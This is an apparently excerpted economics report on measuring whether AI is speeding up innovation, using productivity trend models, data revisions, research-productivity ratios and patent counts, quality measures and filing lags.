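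Even in hindsight, some doubt remains about whether productivity growth changed. Edge and colleagues ran a standard test for a single break in productivity growth outside farming, using annual data from 1948 to 2003. If growth had never changed, a result that strong would still have appeared about 10 percent of the time.

### Two eras and a probability

The Kalman filter assumes that the trend drifts a little every year. A regime-switching model assumes instead that the economy is in one of two states, each with its own average growth rate, and occasionally switches between them. The analyst uses past data to estimate both averages and the chances of switching. After each new figure, the analyst compares how likely that figure would be in the fast state and in the slow one, then adjusts the odds that the economy is in the fast state.

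The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, by Alexander Cline, James Kahn and Robert Rich, finds that productivity growth averages 1.3 percent a year in a slow state and 3.0 percent in a fast one. In a simplified version with these averages and annual noise of 1.5 points, a year of 3 percent growth is about 1.9 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one. An analyst who starts with a 10 percent probability of being in the fast state would raise it to 17 percent after one such year. The probability would pass 50 percent after four such years in a row and 90 percent after seven.

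Abdelrahman and Foerster used a model of this kind for the San Francisco Fed letter on whether a high-growth era had begun. They estimated that the probability of being in one at the end of 2025 was about 57 percent based on output per hour and about 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP. The second figure has probably fallen since, because adjusted TFP shrank in each of the next two quarters.

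Abdelrahman and Foerster also checked how useful such a reading would have been in the 1990s. A model with data up to 2025 easily identifies the boom of the late 1990s, because the data include the years that followed. When they cut the data off in 1997, both probabilities were rising, and output per hour gave the more optimistic signal, but neither was conclusive. They find the resemblance to today somewhat encouraging.

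The resemblance is weak evidence, because probabilities have also risen when no boom followed. Cline, Kahn and Rich report ambiguous rises in the mid-1980s and early 1990s and several false alarms, mainly around turning points such as the 2007–09 recession. The rerun also gave the model an advantage by using today's revised figures for the 1990s, since the figures available in 1997 showed a slowdown.

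Adding other data can shorten the wait. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, started from the standard theory of growth, in which consumption and pay per hour worked share a long-run trend with output per hour. They could not conclude from productivity data alone that a new era had begun in the 1990s. They could when they added consumption and pay, but only once they had data through the end of 1999.

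Cline, Kahn and Rich later tested a version of this model using only the data that had been available each August. It detected the acceleration of the 1990s and the slowdown of the 2000s within about two years. They count the first delay from 1997, but many economists date the acceleration to 1995 or 1996. The slowdown is the fairer test because Kahn and Rich had published their method before it happened. The model showed a distinct shift by 2006 and indicated a slowdown with near certainty by 2007.

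The quality of the data still limits this model's readings. In August 2024 they pointed to slow growth. By November the probability of an era of fast growth had reached 41 percent, mostly because the government had revised the figures for earlier years. The revision added only 0.21 percentage points to average annual productivity growth since late 2019, and somewhat more to growth in consumption and pay.

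### How much the figures change later

Publication lag contributes little to these delays. The data for a quarterly estimate arrive about five weeks after the quarter ends (Fernald, *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, 2014). But early figures can change quickly. On March 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in output per hour for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it had lowered that figure to 1.8 percent, according to the flooring industry news site FloorDaily (*Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026).

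Other revisions arrive decades later. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) tracks the CBO's estimates of underlying TFP growth, the rate the CBO thinks the economy would have had without booms and slumps. The early estimates for four of the years were almost identical to one another, but in the versions published from 2021 on, the estimates for those years are very different from one another.

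| Year | Early estimate, percent | Estimates from 2021 on, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.3 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | About 3.0 |

For 2000 and 2010, the official figures for actual TFP growth changed much less. The CBO had mainly changed its view of how far the economy had been from its normal capacity. Correcting for the business cycle therefore adds a source of revision, because it can take years to establish where in the cycle the economy was.

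Goto and colleagues also measured revisions to the official TFP series. The latest figure for a year typically differs from the first by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.57 times the standard deviation of first releases. The change after the fifth year is typically about 0.4 points, or 0.33 times that standard deviation. Revisions alone could therefore create or erase a half-point acceleration that rested on one or two years of data.

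A larger problem than revision is that most of what economists learn about a year's trend comes from later years' data. Goto and colleagues used a model that allows for revisions to calculate how uncertainty about the trend in a given year, measured by the variance of the error, shrinks as information arrives. After every release of that year's TFP figure, including the final one, 78 percent of the initial uncertainty remains. Another dozen years of data reduce it to 36 percent.

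Utilization-adjusted TFP should isolate technology better than other productivity series, but its quarterly values have changed especially sharply between versions. Sims (2016), in *Differences in Quarterly Utilization-Adjusted TFP by Vintage*, compared the 2007, 2011 and 2015 versions over the same quarters, from 1947 to 2007. The 2007 and 2011 versions have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.59 with the 2015 version, so each shares about a third of its variation with the 2015 version.

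Fernald, who compiles the utilization-adjusted TFP series, had adopted new estimates of how utilization moves with hours worked. Kurmann and Sims (2017), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, found that this changed how the series behaves over the business cycle, enough to reverse some published results. The long-run average stayed close to 1.5 percent a year in all three versions of the series. The series is therefore more reliable for comparing decades than for judging the past four quarters.

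### Waiting times for TFP

The detection rule, n ≈ 6.2 × (σ/δ)², gives the time n it takes to recognise an acceleration of δ in TFP growth, where σ is the standard deviation of that growth. Goto and colleagues put the standard deviation of annual TFP growth at 1.7 percentage points in the latest data. For quarterly utilization-adjusted growth, expressed at annual rates, Sims puts it at about 3.5 points.

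| Acceleration, points a year | Annual TFP | Quarterly utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 years | 304 quarters (76 years) |
| 1 | 18 years | 76 quarters (19 years) |
| 5 | 1 year | 3 quarters |

The two series give almost the same answers, because the quarterly figures are about twice as noisy.

The productivity shifts of the 1970s and 1990s provide a rough check on the rule. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of growth in output per hour is about equal to the size of those shifts. With σ equal to δ, the rule gives about six years. The Council took six years to fully recognise the 1973 slowdown, and forecasters took four or five to recognise the acceleration of the 1990s.

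In first releases, TFP growth has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Noise that small would cut the time needed to recognise a one-point acceleration from 18 years to 9, but statisticians typically revise these figures later by 0.7 points.

Goto and colleagues' estimates imply some serial correlation in annual TFP growth, which would lengthen the 18-year wait to about 28 years. An analyst who calculated the old average from 2007–19, the slow period before the pandemic, would have only twelve annual growth rates, too few for a one-point acceleration ever to meet the rule's standard.

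An acceleration of 5 points would be about three times the standard deviation of annual growth and seven times the typical revision, so neither noise nor later corrections could hide it for long. Still, one year of data would not be enough in practice. TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic, and fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's online database. Growth had averaged 0.6 percent in 2007–19, so the rule would have signalled a speedup in any year with growth above about 3.4 percent, including 2021.

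Waiting for a second year would have corrected the mistake, because growth averaged only 1.4 percent over 2021 and 2022. A real 5-point acceleration would almost certainly pass the two-year test as well. The smallest acceleration an analyst could expect to detect within three years is about 2.4 points, well above the 1 to 1.5 points that earlier general purpose technologies added.

Analysts who relied on methods fitted to the past could underestimate a very large change. With a gain of 0.115, a Kalman filter would add only 0.6 points to the estimated trend in the first year of a 5-point acceleration, and about 1.5 points by the end of the third year. The simplified regime-switching model above would respond faster, with a single year of 6 percent growth raising the probability of a fast era from 10 to 67 percent. But its fast state averages 3 percent growth, so however strong the evidence,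 the model could only indicate a repeat of the late 1990s.

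## Research productivity: progress per unit of effort

TFP growth can rise simply because there are more researchers, and American research budgets have grown for most of the past century. Research productivity corrects for this by dividing progress by research effort.

### Effective researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated this ratio for the whole American economy and for several industries and technologies:

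research productivity = growth rate of ideas ÷ effective number of researchers

Economists can't count ideas directly, so they use growth in total factor productivity (TFP) instead, or growth in something physical such as crop yields. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could hire if none of it went to equipment or materials.

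Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, with all figures adjusted for inflation. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in both years. The other half of the budget grows from $10 million to $40 million, so the scientists in 2000 have about four times as much equipment and material to work with.

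Research productivity can fall even when progress doesn't slow. Suppose an economy's productivity grows by 2 percent a year and it spends $10 billion on research at a skilled wage of $100,000. It has 100,000 effective researchers, and every thousand of them account for 0.02 percentage points of growth. Twenty years later, growth is still 2 percent, but spending is $30 billion and the wage is $150,000. The economy now has 200,000 effective researchers, or 0.01 points of growth per thousand. Research productivity has halved, a decline of about 3.4 percent a year.

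Bloom and colleagues found declines like this almost everywhere.

| What improved | Measure of effort | Period | Research productivity, percent change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole economy | Research spending | 1930–2015 | −5.1 |
| Chip density | Research spending | 1971–2014 | −6.8 |
| Corn yields | Spending on seeds | 1969–2009 | −9.9 |
| Corn yields | Spending on seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2 |
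| Cotton yields | Spending on seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3 |
| Years of life saved, cancer | Scientific articles | 1975–2006 | −0.6 |
| Years of life saved, cancer | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −5.7 |

Across the whole economy, the effective number of researchers grew 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Chip makers kept doubling transistor density about every two years, but to do so they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

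The cancer figures show that research productivity can depend heavily on how effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues measured medical research effort in articles or trials instead of money. Research productivity barely fell when they counted articles but fell quickly when they counted trials. Articles will be a worse measure of effort from now on. If scientists use language models to write more of them, measured effort will rise and measured research productivity will fall, even if nothing has changed in the laboratory.

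Because research productivity has long been falling, a speedup from AI could show up as a flat line rather than a rise. Suppose AI made research 30 percent more productive over five years. At the economy's usual rate of decline, research productivity would otherwise have fallen by about 23 percent, so the two effects would roughly cancel. Analysts should therefore compare research productivity with its old downward trend.

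### Faster growth with a falling ratio

Some critics think the decline comes partly from measuring progress in percentages. Clancy notes that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, that annual gain shrank from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Research productivity therefore fell by a third by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but stayed roughly constant when measured in bushels.

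Economists prefer percentages because living standards have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for a long time, and they want to know what it takes to keep that going. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, set out the model behind Bloom and colleagues' measure, which can be written as

growth rate of ideas = δ × H × A^(−β)

where H is the number of effective researchers and A is the stock of ideas. The number δ reflects how good researchers are at their work, and β reflects how quickly the work gets harder as ideas accumulate. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by H, or δ × A^(−β). If β is 2, doubling the stock of ideas cuts research productivity to a quarter. To sustain 2 percent growth in ideas, effort would then have to grow by 4 percent a year.

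AI could enter this model as a better tool, which raises δ. If δ rose by half, research productivity would too, and growth would jump from 2 to 3 percent. But the extra ideas would make further progress harder, and growth would gradually return to 2 percent unless δ kept rising.

AI could also add to research effort. Suppose spending on computing let total effort grow by 8 percent a year instead of 4. The growth of ideas would eventually settle at 4 percent a year, twice the old rate, while research productivity would fall by 8 percent a year instead of 4. In this model, a lasting acceleration in innovation comes with a steeper decline in research productivity, so someone waiting for research productivity to rise could miss the acceleration.

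### Whether AI counts as effort

Measured research productivity depends on whether the analyst counts AI spending as research effort. In the hypothetical field below, a researcher costs $200,000 a year. In one scenario, the field keeps all 1,000 of its researchers and adds computing. In the other, it replaces 400 of them with computing at the same total cost. The last two rows show progress, in percentage points a year, per thousand effective researchers.

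| | Before AI | Computing added | Researchers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on researchers | $200 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| Spending on computing | None | $200 million | $80 million |
| Progress, percent a year | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Research productivity, including computing | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Research productivity, excluding computing | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

When the field adds computing, progress speeds up by 50 percent, yet research productivity falls by a quarter if computing counts as effort. Each dollar buys less progress than before, but this fall in productivity is not evidence that innovation has slowed.

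Leaving computing out of the measure of effort creates the opposite problem. When the field replaces researchers with computing, it makes the same progress for the same money, but research productivity rises by two thirds because the analyst doesn't count the money spent on computing. The ratio rises more in this field than in the one where progress has actually sped up.

Economists differ on what to count as research effort. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide growth in knowledge by the number of scientists alone, so anything AI contributes appears as higher productivity of scientists. This suits their aim of modeling how AI helps people through the stages of research, from choosing a question to testing an answer, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether a country gets more for its research money.

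Fort and colleagues measure research effort by research spending and also by payroll, either for research laboratories, for professional and management offices, or for the whole company. The payroll measures let them include firms that the official research surveys miss. These measures leave out spending on computing, but this probably mattered little over the decades they studied because computing was a small part of most research budgets. If firms now replace researchers with AI, the same measures will show research productivity rising whether or not the firms invent more.

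Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy have the opposite bias. Their measure of research spending is the national accounts' category of intellectual property, which includes software and films as well as R&D. A company that develops an AI system to handle its invoices adds to measured research effort. AI companies' research spending also counts immediately, although any effect on national productivity is likely to come years later. A boom in AI investment would therefore lower measured research productivity at first, even if it eventually raised national productivity.

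Counting AI systems by the work they do rather than their cost would make the ratio even harder to interpret. If the $200 million of added computing did the work of 9,000 researchers, the field would have 10,000 effective researchers and progress of only 0.3 points per thousand. For any given rate of progress, measured research productivity would fall as AI became more capable.

Publishing the ratio both ways is probably best, alongside the rate of progress and the spending on people and computing. A breakdown by field would also help. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Two fields with the same computing budget could therefore get very different results, which a single national ratio would average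 together.

### TFP as a measure of ideas

Guzey and Rischel, whose work Clancy reviews, argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, even though semiconductors improved, farmers harvested more per acre and people lived longer.

One reply is that oil became much more expensive, so the economy produced less from its labour and capital even though its technology had not got worse. This explains the fall, but it also means that TFP can be a misleading guide to technology for most of a decade. Clancy describes similar problems in the slowdown since 2000, part of which the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes to consumers buying more services and workers moving house less often. TFP can also miss real inventions. For example, a better painkiller may let more people go to work, but TFP hardly changes because output and hours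 rise together.

Errors in measured TFP do little to weaken the finding that research productivity has declined over the long run. Research effort in the whole economy grew 23-fold, so TFP growth would have had to rise from 2 percent a year to 46 percent to keep research productivity constant, and no plausible error in TFP is that large. These errors are a much more serious problem for detecting an effect of AI. Over five years, effort typically grows by about a quarter, while TFP growth can easily double or turn negative, so most of the movement in measured research productivity comes from TFP growth, which is noisy.

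Physical measures avoid many of these difficulties, because crop yield per acre or the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how statisticians adjust for prices. They also show falling research productivity, which is good evidence that the decline isn't just an artefact of TFP. But each covers one narrow kind of progress. Clancy cites the physicist Henry Kressel, who accepts that doubling transistor density has become harder but points out that engineers now put much of their effort into other goals, such as energy efficiency. A measure based on transistor density would count that effort but leave out the resulting gains in efficiency.

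Guzey and Rischel make this point more broadly. They think progress comes mostly from new categories of technology, such as the car, rather than from improving existing ones, such as by breeding faster horses. Every existing technology could get harder to improve while innovation as a whole stayed just as productive.

Bloom and colleagues' medical results are a partial answer, because years of life saved include gains from successive technologies, such as antibiotics and gene therapy. Their company results are a fuller answer, because a firm can invent anything, and any success should show up in its sales, employment or market value. They found that it takes more and more research to raise these by a given percentage, and Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found the same in China and Germany. But a firm's sales can also rise because it enters a bigger market, so company results have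 some of the same problems as TFP.

Fort and colleagues use patents as the numerator instead. They matched patents to nearly all American private firms outside farming and first reproduced the familiar finding that research spending had tripled since the late 1970s while growth in sales per worker had stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and by 4.8 percent in the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker, but the growth that firms' own patents could not explain declined.

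Fort and colleagues found rising research productivity even though their method makes it harder to find. They adjust research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages, which have risen faster, so they measure a larger increase in effort. In Clancy's example, effort would have quadrupled between 1950 and 2000 by their method but stayed the same by Bloom and colleagues' method, which adjusts for skilled wages.

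The weak point is the assumption that patents represent ideas. ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation* (2025) objects that economists give a minor improvement the same weight as a general purpose technology. Fort and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they found similar increases when they counted citations or only breakthrough patents. They acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

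The disagreement affects what people should expect from AI. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is to add more researchers, and AI could supply them. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle lies somewhere between invention and growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In that case, AI could raise the number of inventions per dollar for years without much effect on TFP.

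Estimates of research productivity also depend on which measure of progress is the numerator. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. For example, papers per researcher have risen sharply with AI, but scores for novelty and disruption have not risen similarly.

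### Extending the series to the present

The American government publishes data on investment in intellectual property every quarter and on TFP and graduates' earnings every year, so anyone could update the economy-wide ratio annually with a lag of less than a year. Nobody appears to have extended Bloom and colleagues' series into the years of generative AI. Fort and colleagues' firm data end in 2021, and their patent counts stop with applications from 2016 because the patent office can take years to decide on an application.

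A rough update shows why research productivity might not help much in measuring AI's effect on innovation. TFP growth averaged 0.6 percent a year in 2007–19 and 1.0 percent in 2019–25. If the number of effective researchers kept growing at its long-run rate of 4.3 percent a year, it was about 46 percent higher in the later period. Research productivity would then have risen by about 14 percent, after falling for most of a century.

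This result depends on an imprecise TFP average. Annual TFP growth has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, so a six-year average has a standard error of about 0.7. Moving the later average up or down by one standard error changes the result to anything from a fall of two thirds to a near doubling.

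## Patents: counts, quality and timing

Patents record inventions years before they could raise productivity. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner publishes a description of how it works. Analysts can therefore count inventions, date them and read about them, which they can't do with total factor productivity (TFP). But an application takes years to pass through the patent office, and AI can speed up writing applications as well as inventing.

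### When each stage becomes visible

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) counts applications as they arrive. USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) gives 475,223 new applications for the year to September 2025, up 2 percent. The office's director signed off on the figures about two months after the year ended. The USPTO forecast that applications would rise another 1.5 percent in the year to September 2026.

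When patent applications are filed, outsiders can learn how many there are but not what they cover, because the contents normally stay confidential for 18 months. An examiner then compares each application with earlier technology and sends a first response. In March 2026, John A. Squires told Congress that the first response took 22.2 months on average and a final decision 27.9 months (*Statement of John A. Squires*, 2026). Citations from later patents build up over the following years.

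The table shows when an analyst could first use each measure for an application filed in December 2025, if the average wait stays the same.

| Measure | Time after filing | First available |
|---|---|---|
| Total filings | 2 to 14 months | December 2026 |
| Published applications | 18 months | June 2027 |
| Grants and their stock-market value | About 28 months | April 2028 |
| Text measure, with one year of later applications | 30 months | June 2028 |
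| Text measure, with five years of later applications | 6.5 years | June 2032 |
| Citations in the five years after grant | Just over 7 years | April 2033 |

Because of these lags, two accurate counts can differ. According to Briefly's *IFI Report*, which summarises figures from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, US applications fell 9 percent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019. The USPTO's own count rose. IFI probably counts applications when the USPTO publishes them, so its 2025 figure would mostly reflect applications filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

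Counting granted patents by filing date creates a different problem, called truncation, because many recent applications are still pending. Suppose inventors file 1,000 successful applications every year, and the office grants 10 percent of them within one year, 40 percent within two and 80 percent within three. The counts for the last three years would be 800, 400 and 100, so invention would seem to be falling sharply when it was constant. Researchers usually deal with this by dropping the most recent years, which are the ones that matter most for AI.

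Correcting for the usual delay is hard because the delay keeps changing. The average wait for a first response rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025, as the number of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 to 837,928. Since then, the backlog has shrunk but waits have lengthened. The average covers only applications that received a first response in the past three months, according to the USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*. Squires said examiners had been working through the 80,000 oldest cases, which raises the average even as the backlog shrinks.

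By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but the wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. That would put the wait at about 29 months. The wait for a first response may have peaked, since David Kappos, a former director of the patent office, testified in September that it had begun to improve (*Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, 2026).

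### Citations

Most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so economists try to weight them by quality. The oldest method counts forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. An analyst waits a fixed period, often five years, counts the citations and divides by the average for patents of the same year and technology. A patent with six citations in a group that averages four scores 1.5.

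The division is necessary because citation habits differ between fields and change over time. But it also sets the average score to 1 in every year. Adjusted citations can therefore show that one company's patents are better than another's, but not that patents in general are better than they were a decade ago. (The disruption index, which researchers apply mostly to papers, uses citations in a different way.)

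Raw citation counts don't have this limitation, but AI is changing them. Since July 2025, USPTO examiners have had to run an AI search on every application. The office reports about three times as many citations of foreign patent documents in AI-assisted examinations as in others. An older foreign patent can now collect more citations just because examiners are more likely to find it.

### Comparing the text of patents

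*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) measures patent quality from the patents' text. A patent counts as high quality if its text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones.

One text-based measure of patent quality divides a patent's total similarity to later patents by its total similarity to patents from the previous five years. To calculate similarity, it first weights each word by how rare it was in earlier patents. The weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of all earlier patents to those that used the word, so a word found in one earlier patent out of a hundred gets about 4.6, and a word found in half of them gets 0.7. It then compares patents in pairs, scoring 1 if their weighted words are the same and 0 if they have no words in common.

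Suppose a battery patent contains only two informative words, "sulfide" and "electrolyte", with equal weights. Another two-word patent has a similarity of 1 to it if it uses both words, 0.5 if it uses one and 0 if it uses neither.

| | Words in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patent A | "electrolyte" | 0.5 |
| Earlier patent B | None | 0 |
| Later patent C | Both | 1 |
| Later patent D | "sulfide" | 0.5 |

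The patent's similarity to later patents is 1.5 and its similarity to earlier ones is 0.5, so its score is 3. A patent in a crowded field might share one word with three earlier patents and one word with three later ones. Its similarity to later patents would also be 1.5, but its score would be only 1 because it joined an existing line of work.

Kelly and colleagues score a patent by dividing its textual similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. An analyst can measure novelty, which is low similarity to earlier patents, as soon as the application is published, so it is the earliest quality signal. But a useless invention can also be novel, so Kelly and colleagues looked up to ten years ahead to see whether others had followed. A one-year window produces results much sooner, but it favours fields in which competitors react quickly.

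AI-assisted drafting could distort this measure. If it doubled the number of later applications without changing their subjects, the battery patent's score would rise from 3 to 6. Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score, which removes any increase that all patents share, including a real rise in average quality. A speedup would then appear only as an unusually large number of patents far above their year's average.

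The other distortion is harder to remove. Suppose language models favour certain phrases that patent attorneys rarely used before 2023. The first applications drafted with AI would share those phrases with many later patents but few earlier ones, so they would look like breakthroughs, even compared with human-written applications from the same year. Weighting rare words more heavily makes the problem worse.

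### Reading a patent's value from share prices

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, infer a patent's value from how investors react to it. They take the change in the company's share price over the three days starting when the patent office grants the patent, and subtract the overall market's movement. Most of the remainder is unrelated to the patent, so a statistical filter keeps only a small part of it.

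Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and the filter attributes a gain of 0.1 percent to the patents it was granted that day. The gain is $10 million, or $2 million per patent if the company received five. But investors already thought the office would probably grant the patents, so part of their value was in the share price beforehand. Kogan and colleagues put the probability of a grant at 56 percent, so the gain reflects only the other 44 percent of the value. Dividing $2 million by 0.44 gives about $4.5 million per patent.

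This measure needs only three days of data after the grant, so it is the quickest indicator of a granted patent's value. But it is poorly suited to the present because it multiplies the percentage gain in a company's share price by the company's market value. If enthusiasm about AI doubles the share price, every later patent looks twice as valuable for the same percentage gain, even if it has nothing to do with AI. The measure also leaves out universities, start-ups and other organisations without listed shares. Finally, it reflects what investors think a patent is worth to its owner, which may be a lot even if the patent mainly blocks competitors.

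### Companies that adopted AI before 2022

A more direct way to look for an effect is to compare companies that adopted AI with companies that had not. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) does this for 2,600 listed American companies with 791,040 patents between 2011 and 2021. It uses a commercial database of software installed at company sites, and counts a company as an adopter from when its first AI product, such as the machine-learning tool TensorFlow, appears there. By that definition, 518 companies adopted AI.

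They used a stacked difference-in-differences design, grouping adopters by year of adoption and following each group for up to five years before and after. They compared the change in each group's patenting with the change at companies that had not yet adopted. This controls for permanent differences between companies and for anything that affected all of them in a given year, but not for a change within a company, such as a new research director, that led it both to buy AI tools and to patent more.

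Adopters filed about 14 percent more successful patent applications than non-adopters one year after adoption and 19 percent more after three years. Their adjusted citations were 30 to 39 percent higher. Adopters also spent more on R&D and employed more inventors, but their patents per dollar of R&D rose by 16 to 18 percent, so higher research budgets don't explain the whole increase.

Some checks raise doubts about the size of the effect. When Acharya and colleagues reweighted the comparison companies to resemble adopters in size, cash and market valuation, the effect on patents was similar but only weakly significant, and the effect on citations fell to about 17 percent. They also used each company's 2010 hiring links with universities strong in AI as an instrumental variable, which should affect patenting only by making adoption more likely. The resulting estimate implies that adopting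 AI multiplies a company's patents by about 450, which is not believable. Companies that recruit from those universities may simply be more inventive.

In a placebo test, the researchers randomly assigned imaginary adoption dates to companies that never adopted AI. The test should have found roughly no effect, but it found a 19 percent fall in patents. If the study's margins of error were right, chance would produce a result that far from zero about once in 200 tries. The margins are probably too narrow, or something in the study's design is creating false effects.

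Selection is a known problem in this field. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) cites French evidence that companies using AI are more productive largely because already productive companies are more likely to adopt it. The exception is companies that develop their own AI. Acharya and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that companies patented more after adopting machine learning, but weak evidence about how much of the increase AI caused.

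The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the findings are not evidence about generative AI. A similar study of companies that adopted chatbots in 2023 would need three years of later filings, which would run to the end of 2026. The patent office would not decide on a typical application filed that December until about April 2029, and collecting five years of citations would take until 2034. One widely discussed paper reported a jump in patent filings at a materials laboratory that used AI, but the author's university has disavowed it.

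### Patents on AI and patents obtained with AI

Patents on AI are growing much faster than patents in general. A World Intellectual Property Organization report counted about 18,900 generative AI patent publications in 2024 and more than 37,800 in 2025 (Finnegan, *AI Patent Surge Signals Broader Global and Industrial Reach*, 2026). In the United States, patent applications for AI agents rose 40 percent in 2025 (Axios, *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, 2026). Annual patent grants worldwide for all types of AI passed 100,000 for the first time (Esfandiari, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, 2026).

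These figures show that inventors are working on AI, as one would expect after so much investment, but not whether AI is helping anyone invent. Acharya and colleagues describe how Microsoft used an AI research platform to find new electrolyte compositions, and a patent application covering them followed. Such an application describes battery chemistry, so a search for AI patents could easily miss it. The same search would count a patent on a new chatbot design even if engineers had developed it without using AI.

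The number of AI patents also depends heavily on the definition. In *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues used language models to classify more than seven million US patents. Up to 2018, they found 52,896 that were related to AI with 95 percent confidence and 146,952 with 70 percent confidence. An earlier search by Cockburn and colleagues, based on keywords and patent classes, found fewer than 14,000 up to 2014, while the USPTO's machine-learning method finds far more than either. Baviskar and colleagues also find that companies become more productive after their first AI patent, but this result doesn't cover the use of AI to invent.

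The US has no official count of patents obtained with AI, since applicants don't routinely have to disclose which tools they used. Acharya and colleagues partly worked around this by removing all AI patents from their data. Companies that had adopted AI still patented about 24 percent more than other companies, so the increase wasn't confined to patents on AI itself.

### AI-drafted applications and overworked examiners

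Language models have become good at writing patent applications. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones (Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*). Cheaper drafting makes it worthwhile to patent minor ideas that companies used to leave unpatented, and to split one invention across several applications. Both practices inflate patent counts even if innovation hasn't increased.

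The American totals do not show a flood of such applications so far. Filings grew by only 2 percent in the year to September 2025, perhaps because applicants still have to pay fees and respond to examiners. Those fees changed in January 2025, which may have shifted some filings by a few months. A small rise can also result from offsetting changes, such as more applications per invention but fewer inventions. Squires described another source of error: people who file many spurious applications without paying or intending to pursue a patent.

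Easier drafting affects grants less than applications because an examiner has to approve each grant, but the number of grants also depends on how examiners work. To cut the backlog, the USPTO has required examiners to handle more applications and has reduced their training. The share of examiners who leave in a year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and people GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union, thought the changes could lower the quality of examination. Hurried examiners might approve weak applications, which would raise grants without any increase in invention. Better AI searches would reduce grants by finding earlier technology that rules out a patent.

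Inventorship law also affects patent counts. In the United States only a human can be an inventor, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. Under guidance the USPTO issued in November 2025, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention. A chemist who uses AI to test an idea can clearly qualify. It is less clear who could patent a compound that an AI agent proposed and tested with little human direction, and PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes ownership of such inventions as unsettled. If applicants follow the rule strictly, patent counts will omit some of the inventions to which AI contributed most. If they name whoever supervised the agent, the counts will include those inventions, but there will be no way to distinguish them from the others.

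### The earliest usable signal

Total filings would rise first, within months of a speedup, but they would rise just as quickly if AI had only made applications cheaper to write. Counting published applications in fields other than AI that the applicant has filed in at least two jurisdictions is probably the best compromise. Filing abroad means paying more fees, and often translators and local attorneys, so a company is less likely to do it for a trivial idea. The company generally has 12 months from its first filing to decide, and most of these applications become public soon after the usual 18 months from that filing.

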